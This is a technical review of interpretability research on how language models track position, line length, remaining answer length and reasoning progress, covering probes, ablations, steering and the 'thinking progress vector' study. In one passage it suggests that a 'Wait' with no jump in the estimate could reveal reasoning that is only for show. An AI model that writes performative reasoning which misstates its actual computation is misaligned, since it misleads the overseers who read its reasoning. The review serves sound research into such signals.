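One boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain, because its output rises and falls as the end of the line approaches. For example, one of Haiku's heads produces similar outputs with five characters left and with 17. The model therefore combines at least three heads with different offsets, so that each head's output changes most over a different range of distances from the end.

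| Boundary head | Characters remaining over which its output changes most |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0 to 10, and 15 to 20 |
| Head 1 | 10 to 20 |
| Head 2 | 5 to 15 |

Each head's output lies close to a straight line, but the sum of the outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which the possible values are evenly spaced. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to stereoscopic vision, in which two slightly different views together give depth.

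### Place cells and boundary cells

The features resemble cells in the brains of mammals such as mice. A place cell fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, so different cells fire in turn as the animal runs along a straight track, much as Haiku's count features become active in turn as a line fills up. A boundary cell fires when the animal is at a particular distance from a wall, and the features downstream of the boundary heads similarly respond to a particular distance from the end of the line. The count features also cover wider ranges at higher counts, and animals and people likewise represent larger numbers less precisely.

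Gurnee and colleagues describe the analogies as suggestive but imperfect. Both the brain and the model encode a continuous quantity with many overlapping detectors. However, a place cell tracks the animal's own position, while Haiku's features track a token's position in a line of text, so the comparison does not show that the model applies this information to its own situation.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

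Whether to break the line also depends on the length of the next word, because a short word would still fit in the eight remaining characters. About 90 percent of the way through its layers, Haiku combines the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to predict.

The researchers averaged the hidden states there for each amount of remaining space r and each length n of the next token, from 1 to 15 characters. The two sets of averages lay in subspaces almost at right angles to each other. This lets the model read each quantity without interference from the other, and it lets a single flat boundary separate the cases where n is greater than r, which need a line break, from the rest. In the example, n = 10 and r = 8, which falls on the line-break side.

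On real text, the boundary drawn from these averages predicted whether the next token should be a line break with an AUROC of 0.91. The error comes partly from the simplified classifier, which uses only three dimensions, and partly from Haiku, which has to predict the next word before it can predict whether that word fits.

The attribution graph shows the same two signals combining. Its most influential feature activates when the next word would overrun the line. That feature's two strongest inputs are a feature that promotes the word "aluminum" and a feature that detects the approaching boundary. Opposing features activate when the next word will just fit, and they make a line break less likely.

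Haiku also has features that represent how much room was left when a line ended. These help it predict the first word of the next line. If eight characters were left, for example, the word that didn't fit must be longer than eight characters.

### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses this representation, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the leading directions of the count's subspace at one early layer. For comparison, they also ablated random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. Ablating the count's directions raised the loss (prediction error) substantially only where the next token was a line break, which suggests that it did not simply damage the model overall.

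They then replaced one count with another. With μ_c as the average hidden state at count c, they changed the state h at the end of the "aluminum" text to

h′ = h − μ_42 + μ_c

and varied c. The word needs ten characters, so a count of 40 or less would leave room for it in a 50-character line. The researchers made the change at three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, keeping the two counts consistent with each other. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line. A similar substitution in the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining also changed the prediction. These experiments meet the standard for showing that a model uses a signal, for elapsed position and for remaining length separately.

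The last test changed only the input. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In records of changes to source code, the same heads also attend to the marker @@, after which a new count may need to begin. The researchers inserted @@ into the "aluminum" text, where it has no such meaning, without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break reliably.

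Gurnee and colleagues call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. They tried 180 pairs of characters in the same two places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and the line break usually remained the most likely token. The few that disrupted it strongly were mostly pairs that occur in code, such as >> and }}, and many of these also drew the counting heads' attention away. The marker @@ also misled Haiku when the prompt directly asked it to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. The researchers predicted the failure from what they had learned about the heads, which is good evidence that they understood at least this part of the mechanism.

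### What a probe can miss

The curve explains why the boundary heads work, but a researcher who stopped looking once the probe reached an R² of 0.985, as researchers usually would, would have missed it. Missing it matters most when steering the model, because adding a multiple of the probe's direction moves the hidden state in a straight line off the curve, into states the model may never produce on its own.

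In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, as it answered questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving the hidden state in a straight line from one day to another made the answer jump between days that are not adjacent, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. Moving it along a curve fitted to the model's own states took the answer through the days in order. For ages, distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with how much the model's answers differed, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distance. None of these tasks involves a position in an episode, but a steering experiment on progress that finds no effect, or a strange one, may also have moved the state off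 the curve. Replacing one average state with another, as Gurnee and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the new state is already close to the curve.

Before turning to features, Gurnee and colleagues tried to explain line breaking with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. Some of their probes targeted quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly, such as a combination of the current token's position and the line width. They also looked for the line width at the wrong tokens, because they did not expect the model to store it only at line breaks. In addition, they began with probes for a single direction.

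Progress, t/T, is position divided by total length. In the example it is 42/50, or 0.84. A probe trained to predict progress from Haiku's early layers might do badly even though the model represents both 42 and 50, because it represents them at different tokens. A failed probe for progress is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information, unless the researcher has also probed for position and total length separately and checked tokens other than the current one.

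The researchers found dozens of unsupervised features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but they could not tell how these differed by reading the texts that activated them. The differences became clear only on artificial texts whose width the researchers controlled.

### How far the result extends

The full mechanism comes from one model, Haiku, which outsiders cannot inspect. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in open models and found curved paths in several families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia. Three dimensions held 94 to 98 percent of the variance among the average states in these models, fewer than the six in Haiku. The linear probe's best R² ranged from 0.49 to 0.87 and never came from the first two layers. GPT-2 mostly failed the task, predicting at most 20 percent of line breaks correctly.

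T-Tech wrapped every text at 150 characters, so its probes can't distinguish the character count from the space remaining, and it made no interventions. Its results still add to the case against relying on probe scores. Pythia-160m predicted only 36 percent of line breaks correctly despite a probe R² of 0.74. The Gemma 3 models predicted 64 to 75 percent correctly, although the probe on the 4-billion-parameter version had an R² of only 0.49.

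Other ordered quantities only partly follow this pattern. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. For indentation, attention heads in Qwen3-4B rearranged the representation while keeping its order, much as Haiku's heads do, but those in the Gemma models did this far less. Probes could partly decode the size of numbers, with an R² between 0.54 and 0.69 on new data, but the average representations formed no orderly curve. For bracket depth, more than 90 percent of the variance lay along one direction, but in the Gemma model whose averages were plotted, depths from 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 stood apart. That direction may mainly separate text inside brackets from text outside.

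A follow-up from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), examines whether the model can report the count. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a method that finds, for each word in the vocabulary, a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. When the model was only continuing a wrapped passage, no number words showed up along these directions, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared, and in one passage the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Results were similar across 11 passages. A model can thus use a count in its routine predictions without holding it in the form it would need to report it, so asking a model where it is in an episode may not reveal what it tracks.

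The lines in the Haiku study were also short, at most 150 characters or perhaps 35 tokens, and each head reaches back over only a handful of tokens. Counting thousands of tokens this way would take many more heads or a different method. Gurnee and colleagues did not study how Haiku handles uncertainty in its count or how it combines earlier lines of different widths into one estimate.

In a wrapped document, a model can also infer where each line should end from the lengths of the previous lines. A boundary head compares the count with a width that the model has already stored. An answer usually doesn't follow other answers of the same length, and an agent's prompt may not mention its step limit. A boundary head would then have no stored total to compare with the count, and the model would have to estimate the remaining length from the content of the episode.

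## How to read remaining length and progress from hidden states

Linear probes can decode an estimate of an answer's remaining length from hidden states, but it is less clear what they are reading. The model may be estimating the work left, for example that it has set up an equation and still has to solve it. Or the probe may only be combining the token count t with the typical length of answers to prompts of that kind:

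remaining length ≈ typical length − t

progress ≈ t / typical length

If an answer is typically 300 tokens long and the model has written 200, this rule gives 100 tokens remaining and a progress of 0.67. It gives the same numbers whether the model is about to state its result or has just found a mistake in the second line of its answer.

### Labelling answers and fitting the probe

Merzouk and colleagues ran the most thorough test of remaining length. They had models answer a set of prompts, sampling tokens with some randomness, and kept only the answers that ended by themselves within 1,024 tokens. They labelled each token with the number of tokens still to come and fitted a linear probe to predict this number from the hidden states of all layers. The probe is not given the token's position t, so it can use position only if the hidden states contain it.

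The countdown starts at the value predicted by a second linear probe and stops at zero. This probe's only input is the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. The constant guess is the median remaining length in the test answers, which is the best possible constant. The score is the mean absolute error over all tokens in all test answers, so an 800-token answer counts eight times as much as a 100-token one.

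The main experiments cover Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, which each have 7 to 8 billion parameters. In two of the seven datasets, Count and Countdown, the model has to count up or down between 0 and a number no higher than 300, so the prompt fixes the length of the answer. The other five consist of ordinary questions: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition math problems (MATH), multiple-choice questions that need reasoning (MMLU-Pro), problems with long solutions (OpenThoughts-1k), and factual questions with short answers (TriviaQA).

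The errors for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens, were:

| Dataset | Constant guess | Countdown from the prompt | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Countdown | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

Merzouk and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model and dataset, leaving out Mistral on TriviaQA, and the probe beat the constant in all of them. It beat the countdown by more than one token in 13, came within one token of it in two, and did worse in the other five. On GSM8K with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the probe's error was 32.8 tokens, compared with 85.8 for the constant.

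Most of the improvement over the constant doesn't require an estimate of the work left. On GSM8K, Llama's probe reduced the error by 34 tokens, and the countdown alone reduced it by 26. In the control with labels shuffled within each answer, the probe could at best predict the answer's average remaining length at every token. Its error was 67.6 tokens, hardly better than the constant's. Knowing whether an answer is long or short therefore helps little without also knowing how far through it the model is.

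The probe beat the countdown by a further eight tokens or so, which is better evidence that hidden states contain an updated estimate. But the countdown is a weak baseline once an answer has run past its predicted length. Suppose that answers to some prompt are equally likely to take 200, 300 or 900 tokens. The countdown starts at the median, 300, and reaches zero at token 300. If the model is still writing at token 400, the answer must be 900 tokens long, so 500 tokens remain. Someone could work this out from the three possible lengths and the token count alone, without reading the answer. A fairer baseline would look up how much longer similar training answers ran once they had reached token t. Merzouk and colleagues did not include one, so some of the probe's advantage could still come from position.

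### What the prompt already reveals

The rule above can use a typical length specific to the prompt, because models represent a good deal about an answer's length before they begin writing it. On the natural-language datasets, Merzouk and colleagues' prompt probe had between 0.57 and 0.88 times the error of the constant prediction. For Llama on GSM8K, the probe's error was 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for the constant prediction.

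The same prompt produces answers of different lengths, so no probe that reads only the prompt could have reached zero error. Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten answers to each GSM8K prompt and measured how far each answer's length was from the median length of the other nine. The average distance was 34.8 tokens, so the prompt probe was fairly close to the limit. Predicting from only the prompt's length and the words in it gave an error of 50.5 tokens, which achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the constant. The other half came from information not captured by these features, which could include how hard the problem is.

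Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, studied reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before their answer, on MATH problems with five levels of difficulty. A linear probe on the hidden state just before the reasoning began predicted the number of reasoning tokens with a correlation of 0.84 in one model, and above 0.8 in models of several sizes. They then subtracted the average state for the easiest level from the average for each harder level. The four resulting vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99, and were longer for harder levels, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens. Adding a multiple of this direction changed the length of the reasoning but not of the final answer.

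If a model's hidden states encode that a problem is hard, a probe can use this to predict the typical length of solutions to such problems, even if the model has not planned this particular solution. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) has the same limitation. It reports that small nonlinear probes on the prompt's hidden states predicted the response's length and number of reasoning steps, and that they did so better in fine-tuned models than in base models.

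Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found much less foresight. They used nonlinear probes on the first few tokens of reasoning to predict its total length in 12 tasks. They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on these tasks to produce short, regular reasoning. On most tasks, the predictions correlated poorly with the true lengths.

Two tasks seemed to be exceptions. One was to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list, and the other was to find the largest sum of a subsequence. In both, the model works through the list item by item, so the length of the reasoning is roughly proportional to the length of the input, which is available from the start. A third task was to determine whether a path connects two points in a set of links. The reasoning for this task grows with the length of the path, which the model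 can't determine until it has followed the path, and the probe predicted the reasoning length badly.

These results are compatible with those of Sheng and colleagues. A probe can do well on a dataset that mixes easy and hard problems by telling the two apart, while Xu and colleagues looked at each task separately, where problems may vary less in difficulty. Together, the results suggest that the length estimate at the start of an answer is mostly the typical answer length for similar-looking problems.

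### Moving a probe to another dataset

A probe might also learn only the typical length in its training dataset. To test for this, Merzouk and colleagues applied each probe to the other datasets and counted how often it beat the best constant prediction for that dataset. Probes trained on natural-language datasets succeeded in 29 of 44 cases, and probes trained on Count and Countdown in 2 of 28. Both successes by counting probes were on the other counting task, and none of their 22 attempts on natural language succeeded.

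The counting probes probably learned shortcuts. In Countdown, the number the model just wrote shows how many are left. When Merzouk and colleagues applied Llama's Countdown probe to Count, where the numbers rise instead, its error was 184 tokens, far worse than the 118 from predicting a constant. We would expect this if the probe predicts more remaining tokens when the number is larger.

The natural-language probes must have found something less specific. But the constant ignores position, so a probe could beat it on a new dataset just by tracking the token count and reusing a typical length from training that happens to fit. GSM8K, whose answers are fairly short, was the hardest target, and natural-language probes beat the constant there in only 2 of 6 cases. Llama's OpenThoughts probe had an error of 108 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 70 for the constant, possibly because it was trained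 on longer answers. A probe that measured the work left should have done better on short answers.

### The jump at "Wait"

An estimate of remaining length based only on position and typical length can't jump upwards mid-answer, because the position t rises by only one at each token. But when a model finds a mistake, it has more work to do, so its own estimate should rise. Reasoning models often write "Wait" at such points.

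Merzouk and colleagues looked for changes in a probe's estimate of remaining length in Qwen3-4B. They chose this model because the larger ones made too few mistakes on GSM8K. "Wait" occurred 55 times in 1,287 answers, and the estimate rose at 95 percent of these tokens, by an average of 72.8 tokens overall. At comparison tokens from similar positions in other answers with similar errors, it fell by an average of 0.7. None of the nearly 8,000 token types had a larger average rise than "Wait".

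The comparison matched position but not the word itself, so the probe may have learned only that "Wait" tends to come before long continuations, as Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge. The estimates were also poor. In their example answer, about 800 tokens remained when "Wait" appeared, and the estimate rose from 71 to 277. All 55 cases came from the half of the answers on which the probe did worst.

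Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing different occurrences of "Wait". If the hidden state represents the work the model has discovered, the estimate should jump further before a long correction than before a one-line check. If the probe responds only to the word, the estimate should jump by about the same amount each time. The distinction has practical value if, as Merzouk and colleagues suggest, a "Wait" without a jump could reveal reasoning that is only for show.

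### Adding the probe's direction to the model

Merzouk and colleagues also shifted Llama's hidden states along the probe's direction while the model answered GSM8K questions. At layer 24 of 32, subtracting the direction shortened the average answer from 227 tokens to 155, and adding it lengthened the answer to 283. Between these extremes, length changed steadily with the size of the shift. The shortened and lengthened answers remained fairly probable under the unmodified model, but nobody checked whether they were still correct.

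The results at the other two layers were less orderly. At layer 8, a moderate push towards longer answers made them shorter. At layer 16, the same push made 67 percent of answers reach the 1,024-token limit. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 and the range of strengths after seeing the results for all three layers.

Without a comparison with random directions, it isn't clear that the effect is specific to this direction. A random push of the same size might also lengthen answers, for instance by making the model repeat itself, though reversing it would be less likely to shorten them. The experiment also doesn't show which of the two explanations of the probe's success is right, because raising either a typical length or an estimate of the work left could delay the end of the answer.

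### Unfinished answers

Merzouk and colleagues excluded unfinished answers. This removed at most 0.5 percent of Llama's answers on GSM8K and the counting tasks, 5 to 14 percent on MMLU-Pro, 15 to 16 percent on MATH, and 31 to 38 percent on OpenThoughts-1k.

Assigning a length of 1,024 to answers cut off at the 1,024-token limit would bias the probe towards low estimates, and so does leaving them out. Every remaining answer ends by token 1,024, so no label at token 900 can exceed 124. The probe therefore learns to predict few remaining tokens late in the window, but without the limit, many answers still running at token 900 would continue for hundreds more.

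The exclusion also makes position look more informative than it is. Later tokens have a narrower range of possible labels, so a probe that reads only position becomes more accurate towards the limit for a reason unrelated to the model. The GSM8K figures are nearly free of this problem, while the OpenThoughts-1k figures are the most exposed to it.

Raising the limit reduces the bias at the cost of more computation. Another remedy comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with patients who are still alive when a study ends. Instead of predicting one number, the probe predicts a probability for each possible length. For a finished answer, training raises the probability of the observed length, L. For one cut off at 1,024 tokens, it raises the total probability of all greater lengths:

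loss = −log P(T = L) if the answer finished

loss = −log P(T > 1,024) if it did not

The unfinished answers then count as evidence that long answers exist, and nobody has to invent an ending for them.

### Progress in ten bins

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues probed for progress instead of remaining length. They had three small reasoning models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, solve about 25,000 mathematics problems. They divided each chain of thought into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from. The probes were right for 27 to 36 percent of tokens, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

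The probes' wrong predictions were often close to the correct bin. The best probe, on a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, was off by 1.1 bins on average, or about 11 percentage points of progress. Always predicting one of the two middle bins would give an average error of 2.5 bins.

The training data contained only chains of thought of up to 16,000 tokens. On longer chains, accuracy fell to between 19 and 25 percent for the two Qwen models and to about 13 percent for DeepScaleR. DeepScaleR's average error was nearly three bins, which is worse than always guessing the middle. A probe that divides position by a typical length would fail in this way. If the typical length were 8,000 tokens, then at token 8,000 of a 24,000-token chain it would predict that the model had finished, although the model was only a third of the way through. Long chains may also differ from short ones in other ways that reduce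 a probe's accuracy, so the drop does not prove that the probes divide by a typical length.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues compared the probes with such rules on three other sets of mathematics problems and got mixed results. Their baselines divided the token count by an average length. On ordinary chains from Qwen3-0.6B, the best probe was off by 19 percentage points and the best baseline by 23. On chains longer than 16,000 tokens from Qwen3-4B, one probe was off by 14 points and the best baseline by 37, a gap that position and typical length can't easily explain. But that test had only 40 chains, and on DeepScaleR's long chains no probe beat the best baseline.

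The same researchers also trained models to state their progress by inserting a percentage after each passage of existing chains of thought and fine-tuning the models on the result. A model could learn to extrapolate from its own earlier percentages, so in some versions they hid up to half of these during training. The best model, a Qwen3-4B trained this way, had a mean absolute error of 0.161 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing position by the average length for each dataset gave an error of 0.238. The model was no less accurate when its earlier reports were removed before each new one, so it wasn't just extrapolating from them.

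Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, did not beat its baselines. Its error was 0.28 at best, compared with about 0.23 for the average-length baseline and about 0.25 for always reporting 50 percent. On a set of logic puzzles outside mathematics, the baselines beat every model. Qwen3-4B's error there was 0.157, about the same as on mathematics, but dividing the current position by the median length for each type of puzzle gave 0.061. The similar error across subjects is therefore not good evidence of successful transfer. For Qwen3-0.6B, the median-length baseline's error was below 0.01, which is possible only if nearly all the chains for each type of puzzle had the same length, perhaps because most of them reached a token limit.

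Only a small part of the error on mathematics seems unavoidable. The original Qwen3-4B's continuations of the same reasoning have a spread of 0.027, about a sixth of the best model's error, so a better estimator should be possible.

### Steps and phases

A model might also track which kind of reasoning it is doing, such as restating the problem, calculating or checking, without representing what percentage of the chain of thought is complete. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied numbered steps in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the instruction-tuned version, and one trained on another model's reasoning. They asked the models to write solutions as "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and took the hidden state at the token just before each new heading. For each step number, they trained a linear classifier to separate that step's hidden states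 from those of the other steps.

The hidden states before different steps occupied distinct regions of activation space. Classifiers identified step 1 with over 99 percent accuracy at every layer. For step 5, accuracy was 58 to 77 percent in the first layer and rose above 90 percent only after layer 6. The base model already had these regions, and a classifier trained on one version of the model usually worked on the others. Classifiers trained on grade-school mathematics also identified steps in competition problems and general-knowledge questions with at least 85 percent accuracy.

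A step number measures elapsed position in units larger than tokens, so the classifier gives the same answer for the fourth step of four as for the fourth of seven. The model can also copy the number from the previous heading. Sun and colleagues addressed this copying problem by letting the model write in any format and applying the same classifiers at paragraph or sentence breaks. Accuracy was still 83 to 93 percent, compared with 59 percent with randomly shuffled step numbers. The classifiers are therefore unlikely to rely only on headings, but they could still rely on token count. Shuffling would not reveal this, since later steps come at later tokens.

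The state just before the final answer is more relevant to remaining length, because it marks the end of the reasoning however many steps came before. It also had its own region, and in the version of the model trained on reasoning, a classifier identified it with over 99 percent accuracy at the first layer, so part of the signal may come from the last few words. Pushing hidden states towards this region shortened the reasoning, and pushing them away lengthened it. When the push was more than moderately strong, the model began to repeat itself.

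He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, object to comparing solutions by step number, because the second step may set up the problem in one solution and do the main calculation in another. They assign steps to K phases by relative position instead. Step j of a solution with L steps goes to phase

1 + round((j − 1)(K − 1) / (L − 1))

He and colleagues assign each step to a phase based on how far through the solution it falls. With five phases, the second of three steps and the fourth of seven are both in phase 3. Hidden states formed clearer clusters when grouped by phase than by step number. Normalised mutual information, which measures how well clusters match labels on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.53 for phases and 0.36 for step numbers. But they computed the phase figure within single questions and the step-number figure across different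 questions, so some of the improvement may come from holding the question fixed. The phases are also just a coarse measure of progress. Assigning them requires the total number of steps, which is unknown until the solution is finished, and doesn't take into account what the model is doing in each phase.

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, inferred phases from the data. They compressed the hidden state at the end of each sentence and fitted a model that switches between a few regimes, each with its own rule for how one hidden state leads to the next. Reasoning models effectively used about five regimes and stayed in the same one from one sentence to the next roughly 80 percent of the time. Another language model labelled each sentence with a stage of reasoning, and certain regimes were more common in certain stages.

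These regimes are closer to what the rest of the field calls phases, since no formula ties them to position, but position could still produce them. If hidden states drift steadily as a text gets longer, a method that divides the drift into a few pieces will find long-lasting regimes in a regular order. The structure largely disappeared when Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences, but shuffling would also destroy a steady drift.

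*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) includes the control missing here. It labels passages of reasoning by what they do, such as extracting facts from the question or giving the final answer, and trains one classifier on hidden states and another on relative position alone. Position predicted some labels well, especially those two, which tend to come at the beginning and the end. The hidden states did better for every label in all three models, so they contain information about the kind of reasoning under way that position can't supply. Some of that information may only reflect the wording, because the classifier uses the hidden states of the passage itself, and the wording of a passage that gives the final answer usually makes its role clear.

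### Holding the prompt and position fixed

None of these experiments compares answers that share a prompt and a token position but differ in remaining length. He et al. show why such a comparison matters, using probes that predicted early in a chain of thought whether its final answer would be correct. On a set of logic puzzles, the average AUROC was 0.72 across chains from different questions but 0.52 across chains from the same question, because the probes had mostly learned which questions were easy.

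The same test would work for remaining length. A researcher would generate many answers to one prompt, take the hidden states at token 100 of each, and measure how often the probe gives the higher estimate to the longer of two answers. Because the prompt and token count are identical, a probe that reads only typical length and position would score 0.5. Merzouk and colleagues already have ten answers to each GSM8K prompt, but used them only to measure the spread of lengths.

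A score well above 0.5 would rule out position and typical length as explanations, but it could still come from wording. An answer that has just reached "Therefore" is probably close to its end, and a probe could learn this from the word alone. Merzouk and colleagues found that a probe on the token vectors, before any attention, did far worse than one on all layers, so single words can't account for the whole signal, though longer phrases might. A classifier given only the 20 most recent tokens of text would show how much those phrases explain. A probe on the hidden states would have to outperform it before we could conclude that the model estimates how much work is left.

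## How to test whether a model uses its progress signal

A probe that predicted the remaining work better from hidden states than from the recent wording would show that hidden states contain an estimate of the work left, but the model might still not use it. Early passages of reasoning restate the problem, later ones contain intermediate results, and the last ones often check an answer. Hidden states that represent these things to predict the next word will reveal how far the reasoning has come as a by-product. Whether the model stops could depend on something else, such as whether it has just written a final answer.

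To test whether a model uses its progress signal, researchers have to change the signal while the model runs and check whether the episode ends at a different point. They can shift hidden states along the signal's direction, remove the signal, or replace its value with one from another episode.

### What each intervention adds

Steering the hidden state along a direction can show that the direction affects the length of answers, but strong steering may take the hidden state far outside its usual range. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that when the steering strength is large, a model's scores for the next word converge to values that depend only on the steering direction, not on the prompt. At that strength, the experiment only measures which words the direction makes more likely.

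Removing the signal tests whether ordinary behaviour depends on it. If a model uses an estimate of progress to decide when to stop, removing the estimate should make some answers stop too early and others run on. The result depends on what value remains afterwards. Projecting a direction w out of the activation h sets w·h to zero. If the probe predicts progress as w·h with no constant term, zero means that the answer has just begun, so the projection shifts the estimate towards the start instead of removing it. Setting w·h to its average over many tokens avoids this problem.

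Replacement gives the most specific prediction. Take two answers to the same prompt at token 300, one with 50 tokens left and the other with 600. Copying the component along w from the first answer into the second gives

h₂′ = h₂ + ((w·h₁ − w·h₂) / ‖w‖²) w

If the model uses this component, the second answer should now end sooner. Copying from another answer that also has 600 tokens left should change little. The model produced the copied value itself while writing an answer, so any effect is harder to attribute to damage, although its combination with the rest of the state may still be unusual.

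Replacing the progress signal at one token may not be enough. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), adding a vector at the last token of the prompt affected the output for only about 32 tokens. A researcher would therefore have to repeat the replacement as the answer continues, or measure its immediate effect on the probability of stopping.

Every intervention also needs a comparison with random directions of the same size, because a random direction can produce part of the effect. In the looped-model experiments, a small module trained to steer the model raised its score on 12 held-out tasks from 0.438 to 0.479, but a random direction raised it to 0.458, about half of the improvement. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), which steers models towards or away from using a given reasoning step, includes a random-direction comparison.

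### The thinking progress vector

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, argue that reasoning models use an internal measure of progress to regulate how long they think. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which write their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker before they answer. The researchers labelled token j of an N-token reasoning passage with its progress, j/N, and took the hidden state h_j from the last layer. They then chose the vector θ that minimised the sum of squared errors over all tokens:

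Σ (θ·h_j − j/N)²

The vector θ is called the "thinking progress vector". A small nonlinear network did no better than θ on single states. A recurrent network that received the states in order had a lower error, but such a network can also count tokens itself.

The training sample was small. The main text describes 30 problems per dataset with five answers each, or 150 reasoning passages, about a fifth of which were for testing. The appendix instead gives 80 training problems for Math500 (a set of 500 competition problems) and 30 for GSM8K. The passages contain far more tokens than the vector's several thousand weights, but tokens from the same passage resemble each other, so the vector could easily fit wording specific to a few dozen problems.

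To intervene, Eisenstadt and colleagues added a multiple of this vector to the last layer's state during the reasoning:

h′ = h + αθ

This raises the predicted progress by α‖θ‖². They call the procedure overclocking and tried values of α up to 100. For comparison, they used a prompt that asked for concise reasoning. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 420 Math500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems.

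| Model and dataset | Token limit | Unchanged | Concise prompt | Edit, α = 100 | Edit and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, Math500 | 512 | 36 | 53 | 100 | 148 |
| | 1,024 | 154 | 211 | 201 | 256 |
| | 2,048 | 278 | 316 | 284 | 300 |
| Qwen-32B, GSM8K | 256 | 12 | 16 | 36 | 45 |
| | 512 | 221 | 224 | 245 | 247 |
| | 1,024 | 285 | 285 | 285 | 284 |
| Llama-8B, Math500 | 512 | 6 | 50 | 26 | 91 |
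| | 1,024 | 47 | 107 | 70 | 124 |
| | 2,048 | 112 | 153 | 102 | 142 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 256 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 27 |
| | 512 | 21 | 66 | 28 | 80 |
| | 1,024 | 40 | 85 | 38 | 81 |

The largest gain from the edit alone was on Math500 with a limit of 512 tokens, where Qwen-32B's correct answers rose from 36 to 100. Drawing five answers and keeping the shortest gave only 54 correct answers. The edit helped because the model answered more problems within the limit, 106 compared with 38 without it. About 95 percent of the answers given were correct in both cases. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the edit added only six correct answers.

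Prompting did better than the edit for Qwen-32B on Math500 at the two longer limits, and for Llama-8B in all six settings. Combining the two gave the most correct answers at every limit except the longest for each dataset, but it could also raise the share of wrong answers. For Qwen-32B on Math500 with 2,048 tokens, 37 of the combination's 337 answers were wrong, compared with 5 of 321 for the prompt alone.

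With the concise prompt, the edit also reduced Llama-8B's average output length on GSM8K by about 30 percent, from roughly 500 tokens to under 350. However, this average probably leaves out unfinished answers. The edit reduced the number of answers that finished within the 1,024-token limit from 273 to 211 out of 300. The 89 unfinished answers would add about 304 tokens to an average over all 300 problems, and most of the finished ones took more than 256 tokens, so the overall average could not be under 350. If the reported average covers only finished answers, it may have fallen partly because more long answers were excluded.

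If a model uses its progress signal, pushing that signal towards "nearly finished" should not leave more answers unfinished. For Qwen-32B, this edit increased the number of finished answers in each of the six settings, so that model provides most of the evidence for a progress signal.

### The last-layer objection

Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that the vector is an "active control signal" in the model's computation and not just a correlate of progress. The location of the edit undermines this conclusion, because all that remains after the last layer is to score the possible next words. Apart from a rescaling step, the score for word v is the dot product of the state with a fixed output vector u_v, so the edit changes the score by

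u_v·(h + αθ) − u_v·h = α(u_v·θ)

The edit gives each word a fixed bonus or penalty that doesn't depend on the hidden state h, so it is the same in the middle of an equation as after a finished solution. A bonus of 2 makes a word about seven times as likely relative to a word with no bonus. The edit comes after all the attention heads and MLPs have run, so none of them receives the edited state. Eisenstadt and colleagues chose this location to avoid changing the values the model stores for later steps. The edit can therefore affect the rest of the reasoning only through the words the model writes.

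The vector θ probably favours closing words. The last layer's state is mainly used to predict the next word, and near the end of the reasoning, likely next words include "Final Answer" and the closing marker. A regression that predicts progress from these states will therefore tend to give positive weight to whatever makes such words likely. Eisenstadt and colleagues found that predicted progress fell most after words such as "again", "hmm" and "wait", and rose after "right", "so" and "okay", but these are effects of words already in the text. Anyone with the model's weights could check each word's bonus directly by calculating u_v·θ.

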